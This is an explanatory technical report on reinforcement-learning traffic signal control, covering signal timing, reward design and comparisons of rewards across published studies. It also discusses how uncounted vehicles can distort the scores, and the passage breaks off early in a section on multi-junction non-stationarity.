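# Robustness and stability of multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signal control

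## How traffic signals are timed and how a learning controller times them

Traffic signal control divides time at a junction among streams of traffic that cannot all cross at once. Engineers have long worked out timings in advance from traffic counts, or written rules that extend a green light while detectors still register vehicles. Reinforcement learning is a newer method in which a program, called the agent, tries signal decisions, receives a score after each one, and over many trials shifts towards the decisions that score well. In a network of many signals, researchers usually give each junction its own agent, an approach called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

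Nearly all of this learning happens in simulated traffic. A controller is robust to the extent that it keeps performing well when later traffic is heavier, comes from other directions or takes other routes. The term "stable" is vaguer, and traffic papers apply it to the learning process, the queues and the signal itself.

### Phases, cycles and clearance times

A movement is one path through a junction, such as the left turn from the south. A phase is a set of movements that get green at the same time. A cycle is one full run through the phases, and a phase's split is its share of the cycle. On a road with several signals, engineers also set an offset, the time lag between one junction's cycle and the next junction's, so that a group of vehicles released by the first signal reaches the second on green. British engineers call a set of movements that get green together a stage, while American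 controllers number each movement as its own phase and run two phases at once.

Safety rules limit what any controller can do with these quantities. A minimum green gives drivers time to react, and one shorter than they expect raises the risk of rear-end crashes. The US Federal Highway Administration's 2008 *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, lists a typical minimum green of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit above 40 mph, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. A maximum green limits the delay to everyone else. It also limits the disruption from a broken detector, which usually registers a vehicle all the time.

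A clearance interval separates two conflicting greens. It consists of a yellow light and, often, a short red during which vehicles already in the junction can leave it. The yellow lasts t + v/2a, where t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed and a the braking rate. The red lasts (W + L)/v, the time a vehicle of length L needs to cross a junction of width W. For a level 30 mph road with a junction 70 feet wide, FHWA calculates 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 of red. Neither of the conflicting streams therefore has a green for about five seconds at each change of phase, whatever kind of program orders the change.

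### The controllers already on the street

Fixed-time control runs preset plans, perhaps one for the morning peak and another for the evening. It needs no detectors and suits closely spaced city-centre junctions where traffic varies little from day to day, but it cannot respond to an unexpected surge.

Actuated control extends a green while vehicles keep arriving. Each vehicle that reaches a detector restarts a short timer. The phase ends when the timer runs out while someone is waiting elsewhere, or at its maximum green if traffic never lets up. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, describe actuated control as the prevailing practice and criticize many learning studies for comparing their controllers only with fixed-time plans. The criticism is fair because ordinary actuated control also beats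 a fixed plan where traffic fluctuates.

Adaptive control continually recomputes the timings from measured traffic. Learned controllers are adaptive, as are commercial systems that cities have run for decades. In about 2010, the National Academies reviewed ten of these systems and contrasted SCOOT, from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, with SCATS, from Sydney. SCOOT uses detectors well upstream of the signal and a traffic model to estimate queues, so it can adjust splits and offsets before the vehicles arrive. SCATS has detectors at or near the stop line and no traffic model, and it reacts to traffic measured in the preceding interval. The reviewers found no hard evidence that anticipating traffic works better than reacting to it.

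TRL Software's *MOVA* (Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation) dates from the 1980s and runs mostly at isolated junctions. *Traffic Control*, part of the online manual of the World Road Association (PIARC), describes its two modes. In light traffic, MOVA first clears the queue that built up on red, then extends the green for as long as it predicts a benefit. In congestion, it maximises the number of vehicles served instead of trying to reduce delay. TRL Software thinks that about half of the British junctions that could have MOVA do have it. An older British design standard from Standards for Highways reported that MOVA reduced delay by an average of 13% in field trials. MOVA is much harder for a learned controller to outperform than a fixed plan is.

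### Measuring load and delay

The difficulty of controlling a junction depends on demand, the number of vehicles that arrive per hour. Engineers compare demand with capacity, the most vehicles per hour that the signal timing can serve. Capacity is the saturation flow, the number of vehicles per hour that would cross if the light stayed green, multiplied by the fraction of the cycle that is usable green. For example, a lane with a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour and 40 seconds of usable green in a 90-second cycle has a capacity of 1,800 × 40/90, or 800 vehicles an hour. If 600 vehicles an hour arrive, the volume-to-capacity ratio is 0.75. The junction is saturated when this ratio is near or above 1.

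For a whole junction, Oregon DOT's *Analysis Procedures Manual Version 2* (2025), from the state's transport department, uses the formula

X = C/(C − L) × Σ(v/s)

where C is the cycle length, L the time lost in each cycle to changing phases, and v/s the demand divided by the saturation flow for the busiest movement in each phase. Suppose two one-lane streets cross, one carrying 600 vehicles an hour and the other 810, and the two phase changes in each cycle lose 10 seconds between them. The flow ratios are 0.33 and 0.45. With a 90-second cycle the junction runs at 0.88. With a 45-second cycle and exactly the same traffic, the ratio passes 1, because the signal now spends twice as large a share of each hour changing. A controller that switches too eagerly can saturate a junction by itself.

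Queue length is the number of vehicles held up at a signal, usually including those still creeping forward at the back. Waiting time is the time a vehicle spends stopped or nearly stopped. Travel time is the time a vehicle takes to get from one point to another, and delay is travel time minus the time the same trip would take at free flow.

Travel time, delay and waiting time can differ considerably, even for one car at one red light. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) divides such a passage into stopping, standing, reacting to the green, accelerating and running at speed. At 15 metres a second, a car would normally cover a 600-metre stretch in 40 seconds, but this one meets a red light partway along. It brakes to a halt in 5 seconds, stands for 20 (including the driver's reaction to the green), takes 10 seconds to regain speed and drives the other 487.5 metres in 32.5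 seconds. Its travel time is 67.5 seconds and its delay is 27.5 seconds, but its waiting time is only 20 seconds because that measure leaves out the 7.5 seconds lost to braking and accelerating.

A second car arrives as the queue is dissolving and covers the last 60 metres before the signal at 5 metres a second, without stopping. This takes 12 seconds instead of 4, so the car is delayed by at least 8 seconds, but its waiting time is zero. Anyone who judged the signal on waiting time alone would miss this delay, and the share of delay missed changes with the traffic load.

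### The learning problem

*The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using learned signal control on real roads, describes the usual setup. At each step the agent receives an observation, most often queue lengths and the current phase. It then takes an action, typically choosing the next phase and its duration, and receives a reward, a number that rates the decision. Of the 160 papers in an earlier survey cited by the review, 30% used queue lengths for the reward, 13% used vehicle delay and 9% used vehicle waiting time.

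Kwesiga and colleagues, for example, built a learning controller for a simulated four-armed junction. Its agent observes the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current greens have lasted, then chooses among eight pairs of compatible movements. Its reward is minus the sum of all vehicles' delays, each divided by 300 seconds. The program blocks any choice that would cut short a minimum green or skip a clearance interval, so the agent never has to learn these limits and cannot unlearn them. A real signal cabinet also has a conflict monitor, a separate device that guards against conflicting greens.

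The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which adds up future rewards and gives less weight to distant ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At 0.99, the value in Kwesiga and colleagues' experiments, a reward 100 decisions ahead counts for more than a third as much as an immediate one, while at 0.9 it counts for practically nothing. Future rewards matter at a signal because a decision that empties one queue now may fill another a minute later. The rule the agent learns for choosing a decision from what it observes is called its policy.

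Q-learning is one of the oldest ways to find a policy. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each decision it nudges the estimate towards what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the new situation, a′ any action available there and α the learning rate. Suppose the estimate for holding the main-street green is −40. The agent holds it, receives a reward of −5, and reaches a situation whose best action has an estimate of −30. With γ at 0.9, the reward plus the discounted estimate is −5 + 0.9 × (−30) = −32, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the original estimate from −40 to −39.2. The policy is to pick the action with the highest Q. A table with a row for every combination of queues would be enormous, so modern versions train a neural network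 to estimate Q.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. One neural network, the actor, assigns a probability to each action, and a second, the critic, predicts the return from the current situation. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes it more probable. A few lucky outcomes could change the policy too much in one round of updates, so PPO tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and its training objective stops improving once that ratio moves beyond a narrow band. Kwesiga and colleagues set the band at 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy chose a left-turn green with probability 0.5 and the choice turned out better than predicted, raising that probability above 0.6 in one round of updates does not improve the objective further.

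### One agent per junction

The main reason for giving every junction its own agent is that a single agent would have too many joint actions to choose from. With eight choices at each of sixteen junctions, it would have to choose among 8¹⁶ joint actions at every step, about 281 trillion, whereas each of sixteen separate agents chooses among only eight.

The drawback is that each agent typically sees only the queues and current phase at its own junction and, in some designs, those of its neighbours. A more fundamental problem is that the basic theory assumes an action in a given situation always has the same odds of leading to each outcome. This assumption fails when the next junction is also learning. For example, an agent may have learned that sending a long platoon east works well, but then the eastern signal changes its timing. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and ordinary changes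 in traffic over the day also cause it.

One response is to let each agent learn alone and treat the others as part of the traffic, which is simple, but Chen and colleagues warn that it can produce worse policies. Another is centralised training with decentralised execution, which Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025) define in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* as training with global information and acting on local observations only. This is easy to arrange with an actor-critic method such as PPO, because the critic is needed only during training. It can use data from the whole network then, while each actor needs only its own detectors on the street. This is useful in practice because road agencies report that unreliable connections between junctions are a major nuisance. However, an actor still has no information about a queue beyond its detectors.

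### Why the learning happens in a simulator

A microscopic traffic simulator moves each vehicle individually. A car-following model sets each vehicle's acceleration from its own speed and the speeds of the vehicles around it, and other rules govern lane changes. The most popular simulator in this field is the open-source SUMO. During training, the simulation pauses at each decision point while the agent reads the vehicle counts and picks a phase. The program then sets the lights, and the simulation resumes. In Kwesiga and colleagues' set-up, the neural networks update at the end of each simulated episode.

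Training commonly takes thousands of episodes. If each one were a real weekday morning peak, a thousand would take about four years, and in the early ones drivers would wait at signals whose phases were chosen more or less at random. Researchers can run the episodes much faster in a simulator, without harming anyone. They can also test two controllers on identical traffic, which is impossible on a real road.

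However, the agent learns from simulated traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues left SUMO's driver settings at their defaults, which is reasonable for a hypothetical junction. A survey that Chen and colleagues cite found that 62% of studies used invented road networks and traffic flows. Of its 160 papers, three included vehicles other than private ones, and one included pedestrians. Simulated detectors are also usually perfect, while real video and radar detectors lose accuracy in bad weather.

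### Three meanings of "stable"

Training stability means that performance settles down during learning, and settles at a similar level when researchers repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run. PPO limits each update to make training more stable.

Queue stability means that average queues stay bounded over time under a given demand. If 900 vehicles an hour arrive at a signal that can serve 800, the queue grows by 100 every hour. Delay then depends on how long data is collected, as FHWA points out, and can no longer be optimised as a performance measure. A one-hour simulation will still report an average delay that looks acceptable. Max pressure, a simple rule that compares the queues on either side of a junction, has been mathematically proven to keep queues stable under stated conditions.

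Switching stability means the controller avoids needless or erratic phase changes. The older adaptive systems are designed to do this. SCOOT searches only among timings close to the current ones. The National Academies found that few systems reorder their phases in real time, mainly because frequent transitions can hurt traffic.

Evidence for one of these properties is poor evidence for another. Training can converge consistently across random seeds to a policy that gives a side street so little green time that its queue grows without limit. A controller can keep every queue bounded and still change phase at moments that no driver would expect. But bad switching can also cause unbounded queues, as in the two-street example, where halving the cycle pushed the junction past saturation with no extra traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues use "stable" in another sense when they define robustness as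 stable performance under varied inputs. This sense describes how a trained policy handles different traffic, for which "robust" is the clearer word.

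## A Manchester junction trained on different rewards: why waiting time misleads

An agent learns the value of its decisions only from the reward that follows them. If the reward also changes for other reasons, the agent can wrongly attribute the effect of a change in traffic to its own decision. Rewards based on delay or waiting time are prone to this error because both measures rise steeply with demand, which a signal does not control.

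### Delay at a signal that never changes

Engineers have a standard formula for the average delay at a signal. It comes from the Highway Capacity Manual, the main US reference on road capacity, and there is a simplified version in the National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways* (2024). For a fixed-time signal with random arrivals and no queue left over from earlier, the delay per vehicle in seconds is d₁ + d₂, where

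d₁ = 0.5C(1 − g/C)² / (1 − X·g/C)

d₂ = 900T × [(X − 1) + √((X − 1)² + 4X/(cT))]

Here C is the cycle length, g the usable green, c the capacity in vehicles per hour, X the volume-to-capacity ratio (capped at 1 in the first term) and T the length of the period in hours. The first term, uniform delay, would remain even if vehicles arrived at even intervals, because some would still arrive on red. The second term, incremental delay, comes from random variation in arrivals. In some cycles more vehicles arrive than the green can serve, and the rest wait for the next cycle. This is rare when X is low and common when it is near 1.

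Take one approach with a 90-second cycle, 45 seconds of usable green, a capacity of 900 vehicles an hour and a 15-minute period. The formula gives these delays:

| Volume-to-capacity ratio | Vehicles per hour | Uniform delay (s) | Incremental delay (s) | Delay per vehicle (s) | Total delay per hour (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 450 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 720 | 18.8 | 7.4 | 26.1 | 5.2 |
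| 0.95 | 855 | 21.4 | 20.1 | 41.5 | 9.9 |
| 1.00 | 900 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 13.1 |

Total delay grows 4.6-fold between ratios of 0.5 and 0.95, even though the signal runs the same plan throughout. The extra vehicles account for a factor of 1.9 and the longer delay per vehicle for a factor of 2.4.

### How the load hides a decision

Suppose an agent controls this approach, decides every 10 seconds, and receives a reward equal to minus the total vehicle delay accumulated between decisions. Its average reward is about −21 vehicle-seconds at a ratio of 0.5 and −99 at 0.95. Releasing one waiting car 10 seconds sooner improves the reward by 10. The difference in average reward between the two traffic levels is almost eight times as large as this effect, which the agent has to detect.

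Averaging can recover the effect, but slowly. If half the agent's trials fall in light traffic and half in heavy, and it cannot tell which is which, the difference in traffic alone gives the rewards a standard deviation of about 39 vehicle-seconds. The agent would have to try each of two actions about 120 times in that one situation to bring the standard error of the comparison down to 5 vehicle-seconds, half the difference it is trying to detect.

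Real agents can see more than this. Queues reveal much of the load, and Q-learning compares actions within the same observed situation, so any part of the reward that depends on the observed traffic and not on the action cancels out. The effect of traffic the agent cannot see does not cancel. Six cars at the stop line look the same whether forty more are about to arrive or none. A neural network has a further difficulty, because one set of weights must fit small values for light traffic and large ones for heavy traffic, and the largest errors change the weights most. Minimising waiting time is therefore a reasonable goal at any one level of demand, but it is difficult to learn from when demand varies.

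Chanloha, Chinrungrueng and colleagues (2015), in *Traffic Signal Control with Cell Transmission Model Using Reinforcement Learning*, met a version of this problem in Bangkok. They wanted to minimise total delay and were surprised to find that total delay was not the best reward for doing so. In their simplest case, two one-way streets cross. Every five seconds, 13 vehicles arrive on one street and 3 on the other, and at most 6.9 can flow from whichever street has green. With every road full, total delay grows by 9.1 per time step if the busy street has green and by 13 if the quiet one does. If the reward counts only vehicles facing a red light, the figures are 3 and 13. The gap between the right and the wrong choice widens from 3.9 to 10 because the red-light count leaves out a backlog on the busy street that would be there under either choice.

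In their simulations, the agent with the red-light reward also ended with less total delay. On a model of a real Bangkok junction in the evening peak, it averaged 82.7 seconds of delay per vehicle, against 97.9 for actuated control and 137 for the control then in use. However, Chanloha and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.005, so their agent gave almost no weight to anything after the next decision, which greatly limits what the comparison of rewards can show. Such an agent needs a reward that reflects the consequences of its decisions at once. An agent that looked further ahead might have done better with total delay as its reward.

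Dividing the reward by an estimate of current demand only partly fixes the problem. Total delay divided by demand is delay per vehicle, which still rises 2.4-fold in the table above. Dividing by a fixed number, as Kwesiga and colleagues do with 300 seconds, does not help because it shrinks the rewards for light and heavy traffic by the same factor.

### Rewarding the change in waiting time

Another common repair is to reward improvement:

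r = W(t) − W(t+1)

W(t) is the total time that the vehicles still present have waited so far. With this reward, steadily heavy traffic no longer means a steadily large penalty, but it is less obvious what the reward trains an agent to do. The algebra below is original to this report and uses only the formula.

Add up the rewards of a whole run without discounting, and every W in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends survive:

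return = W(start) − W(end)

A run that begins and ends with an empty junction has a return of zero, whether drivers waited five seconds each or five minutes. For example, if a car stands for a minute, the agent loses 60 points over that minute, then regains all 60 when the car leaves and its wait drops out of W.

With a discount factor γ below 1 the refund is worth less than the instalments, and over a long run the return becomes

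W(0) − (1 − γ) × [W(1) + γW(2) + γ²W(3) + …]

The agent therefore minimises a discounted sum of W. A car that has already waited a long time adds more to W at every step than a car that has just stopped, so the sum weights long waits more heavily. With decisions every 5 seconds and γ at 0.99, a 60-second wait adds a net 3.6 points to the sum and a 30-second wait adds 1.0. Two cars that wait 30 seconds each add 2.0, much less than one car that waits 60 seconds. This goal differs from minimising the average wait, which is the score researchers usually report, though a city might prefer it because it protects a lone car on a side street.

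The factor (1 − γ) also makes this reward unusually sensitive to the discount γ. As γ approaches 1, the differences between good and bad policies shrink towards zero. If γ is much lower, later rewards are discounted so heavily that the agent can hardly connect a car's first seconds in the queue with its eventual release. It then learns mainly from the reward at release, which is 60 points for a car that has waited a minute and 5 for one that has waited five seconds.

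### Twelve rewards at one junction

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known direct comparison of rewards. Learning algorithms have changed since, but few later studies have varied the reward while holding so much else constant. The team came from the University of Warwick and Vivacity Labs, a London company that makes camera-based traffic sensors and later put agents of this kind on real streets.

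They modelled a four-armed junction in Greater Manchester in SUMO, without pedestrians, and calibrated the traffic with three and a half months of data from Vivacity's sensors. The agent received only what four such sensors could supply, which was a record of how full each lane's detection area was and which stage was running over the last 12 seconds. It could request green for the main road or for the side roads, and an emulated signal controller enforced the minimum greens and clearance times. Once a minimum green had passed, the agent chose every 0.6 seconds whether to hold the green or change it, with no limit on how long a green could last.

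The agent was a Q-learning network with a discount factor of 0.8. While it holds a green, a reward six seconds ahead therefore counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one, which is a very short horizon for a traffic signal.

The team trained ten agents on each of twelve rewards, with traffic growing heavier during training. They then tested every agent 100 times at each of three demand levels: 1,714 vehicles an hour, 2,117 (about the observed peak and the junction's saturation level) and 2,400 (slightly more than the junction could serve). They scored each agent by the average time a vehicle spent stopped. In the table, q is the queue at a sensor, w is the time a vehicle has stood since the last decision, v is its speed, v_max is the highest speed allowed and D is the estimated demand. "Time lost" is delay, so a car moving at a third of the permitted speed for 0.6 seconds loses 0.4 seconds.

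| Reward | Formula | Wait at low demand (s) | Medium (s) | High (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | −Σq | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Queue squared | −(Σq)² | 6.4 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| Change in queue | previous Σq − current Σq | 6.5 | 9.0 | 18.9 |
| Waiting time | −Σw | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Waiting time, adjusted | −Σw / D | 6.7 | 9.6 | 17.7 |
| Change in waiting time | previous total − current total | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
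| Time lost | −Σ 0.6(1 − v/v_max), over vehicles and time steps | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Time lost, adjusted | time lost / D | 6.6 (doubtful) | 9.0 (doubtful) | 16.2 (doubtful) |
| Change in time lost | previous total − current total | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Average speed | mean of v/v_max | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Average speed, adjusted | D × mean of v/v_max | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Throughput | vehicles served since the last decision | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
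| *Actuated control* | no learning | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |
| *Longest queue first* | no learning | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |

The agents trained with waiting time as their reward were poor at reducing it. This hardly showed in light traffic, where nearly every reward led to a wait of six to seven seconds and simply serving the longest queue first did as well as most of the agents. At high demand, vehicles waited 26.3 seconds on average under the waiting-time agent, barely less than under actuated control and more than under longest queue first. Under the agent trained on demand-adjusted speed, they waited 14.3 seconds.

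Dividing the waiting-time reward by demand cut the high-demand figure from 26.3 to 17.7 seconds and the medium-demand figure from 11.9 to 9.6, but made no useful difference at low demand (6.6 against 6.7). This would be expected if the reward's growth with load had been interfering with learning. The change-in-waiting-time reward, which earlier researchers had favoured, did worse than actuated control at both medium and high demand.

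The row for adjusted time lost matches the queue row to the last digit, including all three standard deviations. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the published results don't show how well adjusted time lost works as a reward. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues left out rewards that use pressure because their sensors did not cover the roads leading away from the junction.

### Why the waiting-time agent did badly

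The researchers offer two explanations, neither of which is the growth of the reward with load. First, waiting and lost time accumulate over earlier moments, unlike queue lengths and speeds, so they fit poorly with the theoretical assumption that the current situation contains everything relevant. Second, a car creeping forward in a jam is neither stopped nor, as they measure it, queuing. A reward that counts only stopped vehicles therefore does not penalize this slow movement, while a reward based on speed does.

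The results partly support each account. Adjusting the reward for demand closed 8.6 seconds of the 12-second gap between the plain waiting-time agent and the best agent, even though the adjusted reward still accumulates over time and still ignores crawling cars, the two problems the researchers identified. But the queue and time-lost rewards also grow with load, and vehicles waited only about 16 seconds at high demand under agents trained on those rewards without adjustment. Time lost differs from waiting time mainly by including slow movement, so its good result favours the crawling explanation. The result is also evidence against the snapshot explanation, because time lost accumulates just as waiting time does.

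In the change-in-time-lost reward, each term is the delay of one interval minus the delay of the next. By the algebra of the previous section, the discounted sum of these terms equals a constant plus (1 − γ) times the return from plain time lost. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, and a perfect learner would reach the same policy from either. Yet at high demand, the trained agents scored 22.5 seconds with the change-based reward and 15.8 with plain time lost. Dividing a reward by demand also preserves the ranking if demand is steady over the few seconds the agent looks ahead, but agents whose rewards differed only in this division scored 26.3 and 17.7 seconds. Because the goals are the same, these gaps must come from how well the network learned or from luck. With γ at 0.8, the change-based reward shrinks the differences between policies to a fifth of their size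 and adds the noise of the previous interval, which may be enough to explain its worse score.

Luck is hard to rule out because, for each reward, the team kept only the best of ten trained agents and reported its score from the same tests used to pick it. The reported standard deviations measure how much that agent's results varied between test runs, not how much the ten agents differed. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, so this method favours rewards whose results vary widely from one trained agent to another. A road authority that trained one agent with the adjusted waiting-time reward could not count on matching the reported 17.7 seconds.

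### The same junction with pedestrians

In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) returned to the junction and added pedestrians and a stage that gives every crossing a green at once. They compared 30 rewards, each a weighted sum of a vehicle part and a pedestrian part. They again trained ten agents per reward and kept the best.

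This is the closest test to a replication of the demand-adjustment result, and it did not reproduce the large benefit. In the heaviest traffic, vehicles waited 28.8 seconds under the waiting-time agent, and dividing by demand reduced this only to 27.5. When the researchers gave pedestrians 80% or 95% of the weight, the adjusted versions did slightly worse for vehicles than the unadjusted ones. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton conclude that demand scaling generally brings a slight improvement for rewards of this type. Even that seems generous given their results for pedestrians. With equal weights, the adjustment saved each driver 1.3 seconds but raised the average pedestrian's wait from 228 to 324 seconds.

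An agent trained on delay, with equal weights, had a worse failure. Its vehicle waits were among the lowest in the study, at 6.4 seconds in normal traffic and 14.4 in the heaviest, but its average pedestrian wait was 850 seconds at each of the three traffic levels. If pedestrians arrived steadily during a half-hour simulation and never got a green, their average wait by the end would be about 900 seconds, so the agent had in effect stopped serving the crossings. The reward gave it little incentive to serve them, because a pedestrian green stops every vehicle at once, and a pedestrian who has waited ten minutes adds no more to the next interval's penalty than one who has just pressed the button.

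Agents trained on speed or queue length served both vehicles and pedestrians without any tuning of the weights. In the heaviest traffic, the demand-adjusted speed reward with a pedestrian waiting term gave waits of 17.9 seconds for vehicles and 15.0 for pedestrians, against 38.1 and 56.3 under actuated control. The 10.6-second vehicle wait reported for the unadjusted version is another slip, because that version's figures for the heaviest traffic are identical to those of actuated control in normal traffic.

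The pedestrian study adds another explanation, which is that most of the rewards give larger penalties to actions that last longer. If six vehicles are standing at a red light, holding the current green for another 0.6 seconds adds 3.6 vehicle-seconds of waiting. If changing stage takes 12 seconds, including the new minimum green, before the agent can choose again, the same vehicles could accumulate as much as 72 vehicle-seconds. The discount factor applies per decision, not per second, so it doesn't correct for this difference, and these rewards favour holding the green. Average speed doesn't have this bias because it is an average, not a sum. The bias cannot fully explain the results either, since queue length is not summed over time, and the time-lost reward has the same bias but did well in the vehicle-only study.

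### Newer evidence from language models and momentum

Two papers from May 2026 are relevant to the same question. In *OracleTSC*, Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted a signal controller that could explain its choices, so they trained language models with a variant of PPO on a simulated junction in Hangzhou. The model reads a written description of the queues, writes out its reasoning and names a phase, which then runs for 10 seconds.

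Their first reward was minus the average queue. In an appendix, they report that changes in traffic inflow could dominate this reward, moving it up or down for reasons unrelated to the chosen phase. They also report that when they varied the learning rate and other algorithm settings, performance either collapsed or hardly improved, although one learning rate did cut average travel time from 506 to 325 seconds while the queue grew slightly. They therefore switched to a reward based on the change in the queue between consecutive decisions.

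Training LLaMA3-8B, one of the three language models tested, on the change in queue alone reduced travel time from 595 to 391 seconds. Most decisions changed the queue only a little, and the model kept learning from small improvements that were due to chance. When the researchers also subtracted a fixed threshold of two vehicles, so that a decision earned a positive reward only if it shortened the queue by more than that, travel time fell to 175 seconds. Raising the threshold to three and adding a bonus for consistent answers reduced it to 147 seconds in the best of three random seeds, while the other two gave 173 and 244.

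This supports the idea that load can swamp a queue-based reward, but it applies only partly to ordinary signal agents. Jacob and colleagues treat each decision separately, with a reward that covers only the next 10 seconds. Their discount factor applies to the words within one answer, not to future traffic. Such an agent cannot learn that a choice with a poor immediate reward helps a minute later, and noise in the immediate reward affects it more than it affects an agent that adds up many rewards. Language models also add instability, since the same model may name different phases for the same queues. On the same Hangzhou junction, two conventional learned controllers with no language model reached travel times of 104 and 117 seconds.

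Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, propose rewarding the vehicles' average momentum (mass times speed). When all vehicles have the same mass, this amounts to rewarding average speed, so their main experiment nearly retests the reward that performed best in Manchester. They used a simple simulated two-phase junction, a Q-learning network, a decision every 5 seconds, a discount factor of 0.99 and three random seeds. They report the average over the seeds, which is better practice than keeping only the best.

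| Controller | Waiting (s) | Average queue | Vehicles finished | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-time reward | 320.1 | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 |
| Queue reward | 9.3 | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 |
| Change-in-waiting reward | 4.4 | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 |
| Momentum (speed) reward | 16.7 | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 |
| Longest queue first | 314.1 | 64.4 | 323 | 35.7 |

The plain waiting-time reward failed again, much more severely than in Manchester. Between 380 and 382 vehicles finished in each of the three seeds, which suggests that every run ended in the same degenerate behaviour, perhaps with one street getting a green light nearly all the time. The speed-based reward served the most vehicles, but its lead over the queue and change-in-waiting rewards is about 1%, too little to matter with three seeds. In a second experiment with buses and lorries, where mass matters, 519 vehicles finished with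 the momentum reward and 455 with the change-in-waiting reward, with standard deviations of 108 and 61.

The change-in-waiting reward had the lowest waiting time here, whereas in Manchester it was among the worst. The discount factor γ is a likely reason. With γ at 0.99 and a decision every 5 seconds, a reward five minutes ahead keeps more than half its weight, so the agent can connect the start of a wait with its end. The Manchester agents looked ahead only a few seconds while they held a green. The two studies also differ in their junctions, traffic and detectors, so this explanation remains a guess. Changing only γ would be an easy way to test it. Still, a ranking of rewards from one study holds only for the horizon and decision interval used there.

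The longest-queue rule also did surprisingly badly, with nearly as much waiting as the failed agent, although in Manchester it was a strong competitor in light traffic. Mundane and colleagues report a spread of 196 vehicles around its average of 323. Traffic under the rule therefore seems to have jammed in some runs and not in others, so the comparison with it proves little.

### Vehicles missing from the score

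In the table above, vehicles under the waiting-time reward waited an average of 320 seconds, but their average travel time was only 22.6 seconds. Travel time includes waiting, so the two averages cannot describe the same vehicles. The travel time average probably covers only vehicles that finished their trips and leaves out those stuck in the queue, which would explain why the worst controller in the table has the lowest travel time in the study.

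Averaging waiting time over only the vehicles that get through can make a much worse controller look better. Suppose 600 vehicles arrive at a junction in an hour. One controller serves them all with an average wait of 40 seconds. Another keeps the main street's light green and serves 400 vehicles with a wait of 20 seconds each, but leaves 200 on the side street, where they have waited an average of 15 minutes when the simulation stops. The second controller's average wait is half the first's if only the served vehicles are counted, but 313 seconds if all 600 are.

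Vehicles can also go uncounted at the start of a trip. When a road in a simulator is full, the program holds new vehicles back until there is room. These vehicles are delayed, but they are not in any lane, so no simulated detector registers them. This can distort the reward as well as the score. A 200-metre lane holds about 27 stopped cars at 7.5 metres each. Once it is full, the queue penalty stops growing, so the agent receives no extra penalty for leaving that approach blocked, however many vehicles are waiting to enter.

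A run in Jacob and colleagues' appendix may show this effect. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of their three models, with the negative of the queue as its reward, using a simpler algorithm that has no critic. Between the first and second episodes the average queue fell from 104 to 75 vehicles, so the model improved on the measure it was trained on. Over the same episodes the number of vehicles that completed their trips fell from 1,603 to 1,346, and average travel time rose from 440 to 628 seconds. The researchers do not explain the mismatch. Vehicles held outside the network would produce it, as would vehicles creeping along just above 0.1 metres a second, too fast to be counted as queued.

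Chanloha and colleagues avoided the problem at the entrance by placing an unlimited holding area before each road and counting the delay of the vehicles in it, both in the reward and in the final score. For vehicles still on the road at the end, researchers can add each one's wait so far, or stop new arrivals and run the simulation until the network is empty. Reporting how many vehicles finished is simpler still. Throughput was the worst reward in Manchester, perhaps because any competent policy eventually serves every vehicle when demand is below capacity, so the count barely distinguishes good policies from better ones. It is still very useful as a score alongside waiting time, since the count of 381 finished vehicles against 664 showed that the 22.6-second trips were misleading.

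## A sixteen-signal grid and the Ingolstadt network: agents that change each other's traffic

Each Manchester agent controlled a single junction, and its actions could not affect how many vehicles arrived or when. In a network, an agent's arrivals depend partly on the signals around it, whose agents may still be learning, and partly on drivers' demand, which also changes. If an agent's queues suddenly lengthen, the cause could be a new traffic pattern or a neighbour's new policy, and both can produce much the same readings at one junction's detectors.

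### The same volume from a different direction

*Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2020) was an early attempt to measure how much such changes hurt. Its simulation, built in SUMO, is a grid of four one-way west–east streets and four one-way north–south streets, with a signal at each of the 16 junctions. The streets have two lanes, the junctions are 150 metres apart, and every vehicle drives straight across the grid.

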